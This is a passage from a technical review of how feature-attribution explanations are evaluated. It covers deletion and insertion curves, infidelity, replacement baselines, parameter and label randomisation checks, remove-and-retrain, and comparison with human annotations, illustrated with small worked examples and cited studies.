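A shorter explanation can reduce people's unjustified confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct. Some answers came with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others only with a statement of how sure the model was. The long explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that they rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement, where guessing would give 0.5.

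More recent studies don't show a consistent advantage for brevity either. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) tested whether people preferred the shorter of two explanations for a meeting time. The effect of length was about twice as large when one explanation cited two preferences and the other cited four as when the other cited three. This result concerns what people like, which may differ from what they understand. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) found no significant difference in understanding among people who saw a text explanation of a group recommendation, a text with a graph, or no explanation. Since even leaving out the explanation made no detectable difference, the experiment provides little evidence about the best length.

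*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) examined AI responses in general, not only explanations of models, in real conversations. Among hard-to-read responses about finance, longer ones were associated with less misunderstanding. The study was observational, so something other than length may explain the result, but the result is another reason to doubt that shorter is always better.

These results fit a limit on length better than a rule that less is always better. Dembinsky and colleagues describe one metric of this kind, by Rosenfeld (2021), which counts only the excess over an allowance *k*:

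excess = max(0, size − k)

With an allowance of two features, A and C both score 0 and B scores 1, so C no longer scores better than the correct attribution just because it omits something. The right allowance depends on the reader and the task, so choosing it would require experiments like these.

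## How is faithfulness tested by changing the input?

Measures of length, plausibility and coverage do not show whether an explanation is true to the model. This can be tested directly by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the effect with what the explanation implied. Dembinsky and colleagues divide the main tests of this kind into two groups. In *unguided* tests, the evaluator changes features without consulting the explanation, then checks whether the attributions predict the effect. In *guided* tests, the evaluator uses the explanation to choose which features to change first. Dembinsky and colleagues found 10 papers that proposed unguided tests and 75 that proposed guided ones.

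### Changes chosen without the explanation

The simplest unguided test removes every feature at once. An attribution satisfies *completeness* if its values add up to the resulting fall in output:

Σ eᵢ = f(x) − f(baseline)

Here eᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*. Attributions A, B and C in the running example all pass, even though B gives most of the importance to a feature the model ignores. Some methods pass by construction, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, which sums the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. For these methods, a pass mainly confirms that the calculation is accurate.

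To check how an attribution divides the total, the evaluator has to remove fewer features at a time. *Sensitivity-n*, from Ancona and colleagues (2017), requires the attributions to match the fall in output for every set S of *n* features:

Σ eᵢ (for i in S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

If *n* is the total number of features, this is the same as completeness. With *n* = 1, A passes because removing *a*, *b* and *c* separately lowers the output by 3, 2 and 0. C fails because removing *a* lowers the output by 3, not 5.

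No attribution can pass for every *n* if the features interact. If a model multiplied *a* by *b*, removing either feature from (1, 1) would lower the output from 1 to 0, and so would removing both. The two attributions would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1. Evaluators therefore usually measure how closely the two sides of the equation correspond. *Faithfulness correlation*, from Bhatt and colleagues (2020), draws many random sets of a fixed size and calculates

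correlation over S of [Σ eᵢ (for i in S), f(x) − f(x without S)]

Scores range from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). Pereira and colleagues used a related metric, Faithfulness Estimate, in their tests on tabular data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced this metric, and one common version removes one feature at a time.

*Infidelity*, from Yeh and colleagues (2019), measures the size of the error instead. The evaluator subtracts a random change I from the input and calculates

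infidelity = average over I of (Σ Iᵢeᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The first term is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and the second is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better. The table below applies these metrics to the running example, removing one feature at a time for both the correlation and the infidelity.

| Attribution | Sum (should be 5) | Correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
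| A (3, 2, 0) | 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B (1, 1, 3) | 5 | −0.94 | 4.67 |
| C (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.76 | 2.67 |

Both metrics rank A first and B last. Attribution C leaves out a feature responsible for two-fifths of the output but still has a moderately high correlation, so a correlation at that level does not rule out a serious omission.

Adding the same constant to every feature's attribution also leaves the correlation unchanged. The attribution (4, 3, 1) has a perfect correlation of 1, although it credits the unused feature *c*. Its infidelity of 1 and its sum of 8 both show the error. The infidelity formula, however, requires attributions that give the effect per unit of change, as a gradient does. If *b* were 2 instead of 1, its contribution to the output would be 4. Removing *b* would be a change of 2, so the formula would predict a fall of 2 × 4 = 8, twice the true amount. An evaluator has to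 convert contributions into effects per unit before using the formula.

### Deletion and insertion

The best-known guided tests are *deletion* and *insertion*, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed under those names in *RISE* (2018), a paper that also introduced an explanation method called RISE. A deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to the attribution.
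2. Replace the highest-ranked remaining feature, or a batch of them, with a value meant to carry no information.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the original class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has been replaced.
5. Average the recorded outputs, which gives approximately the area under the deletion curve.

A low average is good because it means the output fell quickly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the test needs no human annotations. In the running example, B and C each give two features the same attribution, so their scores depend on which of the two the evaluator removes first.

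| Attribution | Order of removal | Outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *a*, *b*, *c* | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| B | *c*, *a*, *b* | 5, 2, 0 | 2.33 |
| B | *c*, *b*, *a* | 5, 3, 0 | 2.67 |
| C | *a*, *b*, *c* | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| C | *a*, *c*, *b* | 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 |

The test identifies B as the worst attribution, but C can tie with A by luck. This matters in practice because some methods give most features a score of zero, so the order of those features depends on the software.

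Deletion also uses only the order of the attributions, so (100, 1, 0) would score the same as A, although it implies that *b* hardly matters. Infidelity would penalise this attribution heavily.

Insertion works in the opposite direction. The evaluator starts with an input that contains only replacement values and restores the original features, most important first. A high average output indicates a faithful explanation. For A, the outputs are 3, 5 and 5, which average 4.33.

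Evaluators can also delete the least important features first, and the output should then stay high for as long as possible. If both tests use the same replacement, this produces the same inputs as insertion, in reverse order. Dembinsky and colleagues associate deleting the most important features first with correctness, and deleting the least important first with completeness in the sense of leaving nothing out.

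Papers summarise the curves in several ways. The *area over the perturbation curve* is the average fall from the original output, so higher is better. For A, it is 5 − 0.67 = 4.33. Other papers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, or measure the area between the two deletion curves.

A heatmap's shape can improve its score on one curve but not the other. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion scores improved as heatmaps became sharper, while insertion scores improved as they became more spread out. With a spread-out heatmap, insertion restores more of the secondary evidence early, which helps when the model starts from a blank image. Reporting only one curve may therefore favour one style of heatmap.

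### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

For text, evaluators often remove a group of words in one step. DeYoung and colleagues (2019) defined two metrics for a *rationale*, the set of words that an explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the rationale)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the rationale alone)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% probability of being positive, and the explanation picks out the word "superb". If the probability falls to 30% without that word, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If the word alone gives a probability of 85%, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are best, because sufficiency measures how far the probability falls when the model sees only that word.

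Deletion curves also work for text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a version that removes 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and records how often the predicted class changes. A larger area under this curve is better, whereas a smaller area is usually better for deletion curves. This version does not measure changes in probability that leave the prediction the same.

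### Redundant features

Removing a feature may have no effect because another feature provides the same information. Suppose the bank's model used whichever of two income records was higher:

h = 3a + 2 × max(b, c)

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 5. Removing only *b* or only *c* changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 3. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the attribution (3, 0, 0) gets a perfect infidelity of 0, although it omits the effect of income. A completeness check reveals the omission because the attribution adds up to 3 instead of 5. Removing *b* and *c* together also reveals it, because the output falls by 2 although both features have an attribution of 0.

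A deletion test doesn't reveal this problem. With the attribution (3, 1, 1), which gives each income record some credit, the test removes *a* first and then the two records, so the outputs are 2, 2 and 0. The attribution (5, 0, 0) produces the same outputs, whichever record the test removes first. Comprehensiveness has a similar weakness. If the film review contained both "superb" and "brilliant", removing either word might barely change the prediction, and an explanation that named only one of them would look wrong. Removing features in groups helps, but testing every possible group is impractical for an input with many features.

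### What should replace a removed feature?

Most models need a value for every feature, so an evaluator can rarely leave one out and usually has to replace its value instead. Dembinsky and colleagues list many possible replacements, and each common type has its own drawback.

| Replacement | What the evaluator does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Sets the feature to 0, often black in an image | Zero may itself be informative, as with an income of 0 |
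| Mean | Uses the average value or colour | A feature already near its average seems unimportant |
| Blur | Smooths the removed part of the image | Coarse shapes and colours remain |
| Noise | Adds or substitutes random values | The result looks unlike real data and varies between runs |
| Generated content | Has another model fill the gap | The new content may restore or add evidence |

The choice of replacement can change which method ranks highest. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with 11 replacements. The deletion ranking changed so much between replacements that an evaluator could choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

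They also proved that the problem occurs in linear models. If the evaluator replaces features with zero, methods that account for each feature's value, such as Integrated Gradients, get the best deletion scores. If the evaluator adds uniform random noise, methods that use only the gradient score best.

In the running example at (1, 2, 1), setting *a* to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting *b* to zero lowers it by 4, so *b* matters more. But adding the same random amount to either feature changes the output by three times that amount for *a* and twice that amount for *b*, so *a* matters more. Both rankings are correct, but they are answers to different questions. A deletion score is therefore not fully specified unless the paper also reports what replaced the deleted values.

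The choice of replacement can also change comparisons between models. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared several types of classifier, each with its own explanation method, on maps of defects in silicon wafers. When pixels were replaced with zero, which represents the background in these maps, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) had an advantage. With blur, a convolutional network scored best and the two transformers came last. The deletion score of one of them, Swin-Tiny, worsened from 0.440 to 0.700 (lower is better).

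Researchers handle this dependence in different ways. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chooses the mean colour in advance as its main replacement, then repeats the test with blur. With blur, the new method no longer consistently beats its rival. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean and blurred replacements. Averaging makes it harder to pick a replacement that favours a particular method, but it can hide that a method wins with only one replacement. Reporting each result separately, as *MambaLIFT* does, is more informative.

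### Are the altered inputs too strange?

The main objection to these tests is that altered inputs are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on. The model's output may therefore fall because the image is unusual rather than because the removed part was important. This may affect some explanation methods more than others, since removing scattered pixels changes an image differently from removing one compact block.

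Picard and colleagues measured an altered image's strangeness by its distance from the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images very far from the training images. For deletion, most of the score came from images fairly close to them, because the test starts with the original photograph and the output usually falls early. *Making Sense of Dependence* favors deletion for the same reason.

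Changing the replacement still affected insertion rankings less than deletion rankings. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion gives the best scores to whichever method makes the image look familiar again in the fewest steps, almost regardless of the replacement. If so, insertion's stability is not evidence that it measures faithfulness well.

They also found that the model predicted some class with high confidence for most images made entirely of replacement values. An image that looks blank to a person may therefore still contain evidence that the model uses to predict a class.

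### Attempts to fix the problem

A simple precaution is to compare each method with random deletion of the same number of features. If the output fell only because the altered input was strange, random deletion should lower it about as much. In the breast MRI study described earlier, Grad-CAM's ranking did much better than random order, so it was informative. The comparison is imperfect, though, when random deletion scatters small holes over the image and deletion guided by the heatmap removes a solid region.

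The breast MRI study also avoided painting over the image by removing patches from the model's computation. Picard and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2022), who suggest that removal is somewhat better defined for vision transformers, which treat an image as separate patches. Patches can't be removed this way in most convolutional networks.

Rong and colleagues (2022) developed ROAD (Remove and Debias), which makes removed pixels less conspicuous by filling each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They were partly responding to tests that retrain the model on altered images. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) explains that Rong and colleagues showed that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, cutting out a bicycle leaves a bicycle-shaped hole. They reported that ROAD gave more consistent results between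 deleting the most important pixels first and deleting the least important first, and that it needed up to 99% less computation than retraining. However, two tests can agree and still share an error. ROAD also relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it cannot be applied directly to tabular data such as loan applications.

Image generators can produce more realistic replacements. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a test that uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw the regions an explanation marks as important so that they resemble the model's second most likely class. The test then checks whether the prediction switches to that class. It separated explanation methods more clearly than deleting, blurring or averaging pixels, and its results held across several models and datasets. However, it measures whether new evidence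 in a region can change the prediction, which is not quite the same as whether the original prediction relied on that region.

Picard and colleagues give a case in which realistic replacement fails. Suppose a model labels a photograph "husky" only because of snow in the background. A faithful explanation marks the snow, but the generator replaces it with more snow because that fits the rest of the picture. The prediction stays the same, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score. An explanation that wrongly marks the dog also scores poorly, since replacing the dog with snow adds to the model's evidence for "husky".

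Their solution is to compute a blank image for each model, chosen to make the inputs to the model's final layer as close to zero as possible. This image removed information more effectively than existing replacements while staying closer to familiar data. It was still a compromise between the two aims, and improving on earlier compromises does not show that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

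The remaining option is to train the model to handle missing features. F-Fidelity, by Zheng and colleagues (2024), fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts removed, then limits how much the test removes so that the altered inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning. The researchers tested it on explanations they had degraded by varying amounts, and it recovered the correct ranking better than earlier metrics. This is stronger evidence than consistency between tests because the correct ranking was known in advance. But the fine-tuned model is not quite the one in use, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that training with random removal may make the test less faithful to what causes the original model's outputs. Remove-and-retrain tests go further and train a new model for each level of removal.

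### Optimising the curves directly

If insertion and deletion curves measure faithfulness, the explanation with the best curves should be the best one. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, built Ra-NEM on this assumption. It is a second neural network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input and ranks the pixels of an image by importance.

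They trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 images while leaving the classifier unchanged. They drew six random values of *k* for each image. For each value, they kept roughly the top *k* pixels in the ranking, replaced the rest with zeros, noise or blur, and rewarded Ra-NEM according to the probability that the classifier still gave to its original prediction. Averaged over many values of *k*, this reward is the area under the insertion curve. Choosing the top *k* pixels is all-or-nothing and gives the network no gradient to learn from, so during training they added random noise to the ranking and used a smooth approximation of the choice.

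The researchers tested Ra-NEM and eight other methods on 1,000 images and four classifiers. The score was the area under the insertion curve (with blur as the replacement) minus the area under the deletion curve (with zeros as the replacement).

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
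| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM had the highest average score, 0.494, and took about 0.004 seconds per explanation, compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE. However, it ranked fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking without testing it on the image being explained, so it sometimes focuses on the wrong area. Their comparison with gradient methods improved by a noise filter is less reliable, because it appears to compare Ra-NEM's score on ResNet50 alone, 0.607, with the other methods' averages over all four classifiers.

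The size of Ra-NEM's lead depended on the replacement. On ConvNeXt, its advantage over RISE was 0.199 when both curves used zeros but 0.063 when both used blur. Møller and colleagues describe the ranking of methods as stable, and among the three methods they compared this way, RISE beat Integrated Gradients with zeros, noise and blur. But their main test on the same classifier used blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, and there Integrated Gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253.

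Some evidence suggests that Ra-NEM did not merely exploit one replacement. Versions trained with only zeros, only noise or only blur scored between 0.450 and 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost as well as the version trained with all three. Ra-NEM also did best on a test of how much of an image must be removed before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, the figure was 17% for Ra-NEM and 24% for RISE. But that test is also a form of deletion, so it provides little independent support.

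A good insertion score does not guarantee a good deletion score. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion curve separately for each image. On ResNet50, their rankings had an insertion score of 0.849, against 0.566 for the best established method, but their deletion score of 0.207 was the worst in the comparison.

The high insertion scores came largely from pixels that produced the right output by a different route through the network, rather than from finding the evidence behind the original prediction. When Zhang and McMillan gave the procedure an all-black image instead of a photograph, it still created patterns that made ResNet50 predict the requested class 97.1% of the time. When they switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction, the optimised rankings kept 82% of their insertion score, while the other methods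 listed kept between 38% and 46%.

A small model can show the same effect. Suppose its output is the larger of 2*a* and 3*bc*. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 3, which comes from *b* and *c*, and removing *a* changes nothing. An insertion test that restores *a* first gives outputs of 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.33. Restoring *b* and *c* first gives 0, 3 and 3, an average of 2. The best insertion score therefore goes to a ranking that starts with *a*, which had no effect on the original output. This ranking would do worse on a deletion test, since removing *a* first leaves the output at 3.

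Zhang and McMillan reduced the problem by preventing the optimisation from pushing internal activations away from their original values. The strictest version scored 0.590 for insertion on ResNet50, still above the best established method. It produced the requested class from a black image only 0.1% of the time. They recommend accompanying insertion scores with a check like this. They didn't test whether more realistic replacements, such as ROAD's, would also prevent the exploit.

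Ra-NEM may be less vulnerable because it has to learn a general rule from thousands of images and cannot search for a trick that works on only one. However, Møller and colleagues did not run either of Zhang and McMillan's checks. They found that Ra-NEM's rankings changed almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights, but this is only weak evidence that the original rankings were faithful. Randomising the weights changes the activations that Ra-NEM uses, which would disrupt its output even if the original rankings were unfaithful.

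Goodhart's law applies to these curves as it does to the distance measures for counterfactuals. A good curve is evidence that the ranking controls the output under the chosen replacements, but it is weaker evidence about the original computation if the method optimised that curve. Direct optimisation is still useful for judging other methods, because it shows how much better a ranking could score. On ConvNeXt, for example, RISE scored 0.253, slightly more than half of Ra-NEM's score, so RISE's pixel ranking was far from the best available by this measure.

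## What do tests that change the model or use a known answer show?

Tests that alter the input can mislead when the altered input is unlike anything the model has seen. An evaluator can avoid this by altering the model instead, or by setting a task whose answer is known in advance. Both approaches have their own problems, mostly because the altered or specially prepared model is not the one people want explained.

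### Randomising parameters and labels

The *parameter randomisation test* checks whether an explanation changes when random numbers replace a network's learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the input, until the whole network was random. They also randomised single layers, keeping the learned weights in the others. Their similarity measures included rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels, and SSIM (structural similarity), which compares small patches of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

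Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation heatmap by Grad-CAM's. Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients and *gradient × input*, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation reflected this similarity when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they included the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

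The running example shows why an outline can remain visible after the model's weights are randomized. At (1, 0, 1), gradient × input gives (3, 0, 0) for f = 3a + 2b. If random weights turned the model into −2a + 4b + c, the method would give (−2, 0, 1). The attribution of *b* is zero both times because *b* itself is zero. Similarly, the black background of a handwritten digit gets zero attribution whatever the weights are, so the shape of the digit stays visible.

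The earlier experiment with shuffled labels is called the *label randomisation test*. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels. The test checks whether an explanation reflects the relation between inputs and labels. If a heatmap for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

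Gradients and Grad-CAM also changed substantially in this test, while Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit. Guided Backpropagation's result is hard to interpret because a network that has memorised an image's label must still recognise the image, and it may do so by the strokes of the digit. A heatmap of the strokes could then be faithful to both networks.

### Does the task decide the result?

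Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make a similar objection to the parameter test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In a picture of a handwritten digit, a random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is in the image, and a trained network should respond to it because it determines the label. Similar heatmaps would then result from the task rather than from a fault in the method.

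They therefore designed tasks in which the right heatmap for a trained network should differ from the one for a random network. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label was always the object from one group of five classes, so the network had to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. In both tasks, Guided Backpropagation marked the relevant object and gave a visibly different heatmap for the random network, as plain gradients did.

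This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never responds to the model, but it doesn't show that the method responds well enough to be useful. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example heatmaps, although they knew where the right answer lay. On the photograph pairs, the network was only about 77% accurate, so it may not always have relied on the intended features. They conclude that the test is too weak for choosing between methods, since both methods they compared pass it when the task is suitable.

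### Noise and the unchanged part of the network

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation does badly when evaluators randomise the model. But it was much better than plain gradients, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients at identifying the regions that mattered to the output, which Binder and colleagues tested by replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred patches. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs, showed the same pattern.

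The randomisation test gives noise high scores. Two unrelated random images have an SSIM close to zero, so a method that returned random numbers would get an almost perfect score. Rerunning the method on the unchanged model would reveal that its output was random, but it would not reveal the noise in a gradient map, which comes from the network and repeats exactly. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so they may score well for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

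The other reason is that randomising a network from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact. Suppose the lower layer of a network passes on *a* and *b* but discards *c*, and the upper layer computes 3a + 2b. Randomising the upper layer changes the 3 and the 2, but *c* still has no effect on the output. A faithful attribution must assign zero to *c* both before and after randomisation, so the two explanations should remain partly alike.

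Binder and colleagues also proved that strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay dominant. Their formula implies that if one group of signals is at least five times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group will make the larger positive contribution under random weights at most about 6% of the time. Some networks, such as ResNets, change even less because their *skip connections* carry signals past a layer unaltered. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP heatmap hardly changed, which was the correct response, but the test would have penalised it.

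They conclude that the test can show whether an explanation responds to randomisation at all, but cannot rank the methods whose explanations do. This seems right, because beyond a certain point a larger change is a sign of noise. Their evidence that Guided Backpropagation is better than gradients is less reliable, since it comes from a test that alters the input and so has the problems described above. They acknowledge that tests that alter the input are imperfect too, but point out that these at least use the trained model, whereas a half-random network is unlike any that people would use.

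### Revised randomisation tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs to the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). One of them, *Smooth MPRT*, makes about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input and averages their heatmaps before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also randomises the network from the input upwards, so that no intact lower layers feed the random ones.

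*Efficient MPRT* randomises the whole network at once and measures whether the explanation becomes more disordered:

score = (ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before)

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. A positive score means the explanation became more complex once the network had lost what it had learned.

Averaging out the noise made gradient methods look worse and left Guided Backpropagation almost unchanged, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either noise accounts for only a small part of the gap between methods, or averaging 50 copies removes only some of the noise.

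Efficient MPRT changed the ranking much more and put Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods. It also gave random attributions lower ranks than the original test did, as a sound test should. Yet in some settings it ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP below random attributions, by small margins. Hedström and colleagues report that every method they tested changed to some degree, so all of them, including Guided Backpropagation, pass if an explanation only has to change.

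A weakness of the histogram is that it records which values occur but not where. If randomising the model changed the attribution from (3, 2, 0) to (0, 3, 2), every feature would have a new score, but the histogram would be identical and Efficient MPRT would give zero. Efficient MPRT therefore measures a change in disorder, which is not the same as dependence on the model.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests for reliability. A reliable test's results should stay stable after trivial disturbances to the input or model and change after severe ones. Every version scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the two new versions came first in each of the 16 comparisons, but often by less than the variation between runs.

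Recent papers still use the simple version. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that selects the pixels needed to preserve an output, and tests it by randomising the whole network. On 100 photographs, the regions selected before and after randomisation overlapped by only 4%. This is good evidence that the method responds to the model, and randomising every layer avoids the problem of intact lower layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* randomises only the last three layers and describes the variant with the lowest similarity as performing "best". Binder and colleagues advise against this kind of ranking, although the paper cites their criticism and treats the test as a complementary check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

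### Removing features and retraining

*Remove-and-retrain*, or ROAR, alters the model for a different purpose. Deleting pixels may lower a model's accuracy only because the images look strange, so Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained new models that were used to such images. The test has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
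2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method.

The researchers applied this to 18 methods and variants on three photo collections: ImageNet (general objects), Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). They trained five ResNet-50 networks on each altered dataset because retraining gives slightly different results each time. For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

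A network trained on intact ImageNet images was 76.68% accurate. Removing 90% of the pixels at random reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike the training images, not because information was lost.

The basic methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) did badly. Removing the pixels each ranked highest hurt the retrained network's performance no more than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages several estimates, did worse than a single estimate. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the estimates before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

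Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

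### What retraining hides

The artificial data show that ROAR can identify which features carry information, but not that it can identify which features a particular model uses. In the earlier example, *b* always equals *c*, and f = 3a + 2b depends on *b*. Removing *b* and retraining still made *b* look unimportant, because the new model could use *c* instead.

The problem remains when the evaluator removes several features. The table compares the correct attribution for f with one that includes *c* instead of *b*. After each removal, it shows f's output at (1, 1, 1) and the share of the variation in the bank's scores that a retrained linear model could explain. The share is calculated assuming that *a* and *b* vary independently and by the same amount.

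| Attribution | Order of removal | Output of f | Explained after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0), correct | *a*, *b*, *c* | 2, 0, 0 | 31%, 31%, 0% |
| (3, 0, 2), wrong | *a*, *c*, *b* | 2, 2, 0 | 31%, 31%, 0% |

Deletion without retraining gives the two attributions different scores, while ROAR gives them identical scores. Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not fall until the evaluator has removed a whole set of redundant features, and they recommend looking for a sudden drop as more are removed. The drop from 31% to 0% shows that *b* and *c* matter together, but the evaluator cannot tell from the retrained models which of them f uses.

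*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that Hooker and colleagues observed no such case in practice, but one would be hard to recognise. For example, in a test on small photographs in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed when the ranking came from Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP (which approximates Shapley values). These methods may have ranked the wrong pixels highest, or they may have ranked the right ones highest but in a scattered pattern, so that the new network could recover the same information from neighbouring pixels.

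The same experiment supports the second possibility at least in part. Grad-CAM, which draws smooth heatmaps, did slightly better than the paper's own method. When the researchers smoothed their method's heatmaps, the difference disappeared. Smoothing adds no information about the model, but it causes the test to remove pixels in solid blocks, which are harder to reconstruct from the remaining pixels.

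Retraining can also make a good explanation look bad. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the new network learns to identify the class from the shape of the removed area, such as the bicycle-shaped hole mentioned earlier, so its accuracy no longer shows how much information the image has lost. A precise outline of the bicycle could therefore score worse than a vague blob. ROAR is best seen as a measure of how much irreplaceable information a method finds in the data, which is useful for selecting features but is only indirect evidence about the original model.

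### Removing training examples

Retraining can also test explanations that identify influential training cases, and Dembinsky and colleagues describe two versions of this test. Guo and colleagues (2020) remove the identified cases, retrain the model and measure how much its error on the explained input changes. The change should be large in either direction, since a case may have lowered or raised the error. Krishnan and Wu (2017) keep the identified cases, randomly flip the labels of all the others and retrain. If only the identified cases mattered, the prediction should stay the same.

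Retraining is a better test of explanations that cite influential training cases than of those that cite features, because influence is about what the model would have learned from different data. Redundancy is still a problem. If two past applicants were identical, removing just one might change nothing, even if the pair together decided the outcome. Retraining a neural network also changes its predictions by chance, so the evaluator needs to compare the effect with the effect of removing random cases. Krishnan and Wu's version of the test is very demanding for models such as linear regression, because every training case affects every weight and no short list of cases could be complete.

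### Comparing heatmaps with human annotations

An evaluator can also leave the model unchanged and compare its explanations with an answer fixed in advance. Comparison with labelled or synthetic datasets is the largest of the 41 groups in VXAI, with 119 sources. Of these, 69 use human annotations and 50 use synthetic data. The annotations may be reasons people gave for their own decisions, but they are often boxes or outlines drawn around objects for another purpose.

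In the *pointing game*, a method's score is the share of images in which its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the annotated region. Another metric measures the share of total attribution that falls inside the region. *Intersection over union* (IoU) takes all pixels that reach a threshold and divides the area where they overlap the annotated region by the combined area of the two.

These metrics can disagree. Suppose an image is a row of five cells, the dog occupies the middle three, and the threshold for IoU is 2.

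| Heatmap | Pointing game | Attribution inside | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 5 2 2 | Hit | 80% | 50% |
| 4 2 2 2 0 | Miss | 60% | 75% |

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring cell, so the first heatmap does well even though it barely marks one end of the dog. The second does well on IoU because it covers the whole dog, although its highest score is in the background. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite evidence that trivial methods can do well on such comparisons. Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, so a method that always marked the centre would often win the pointing game.

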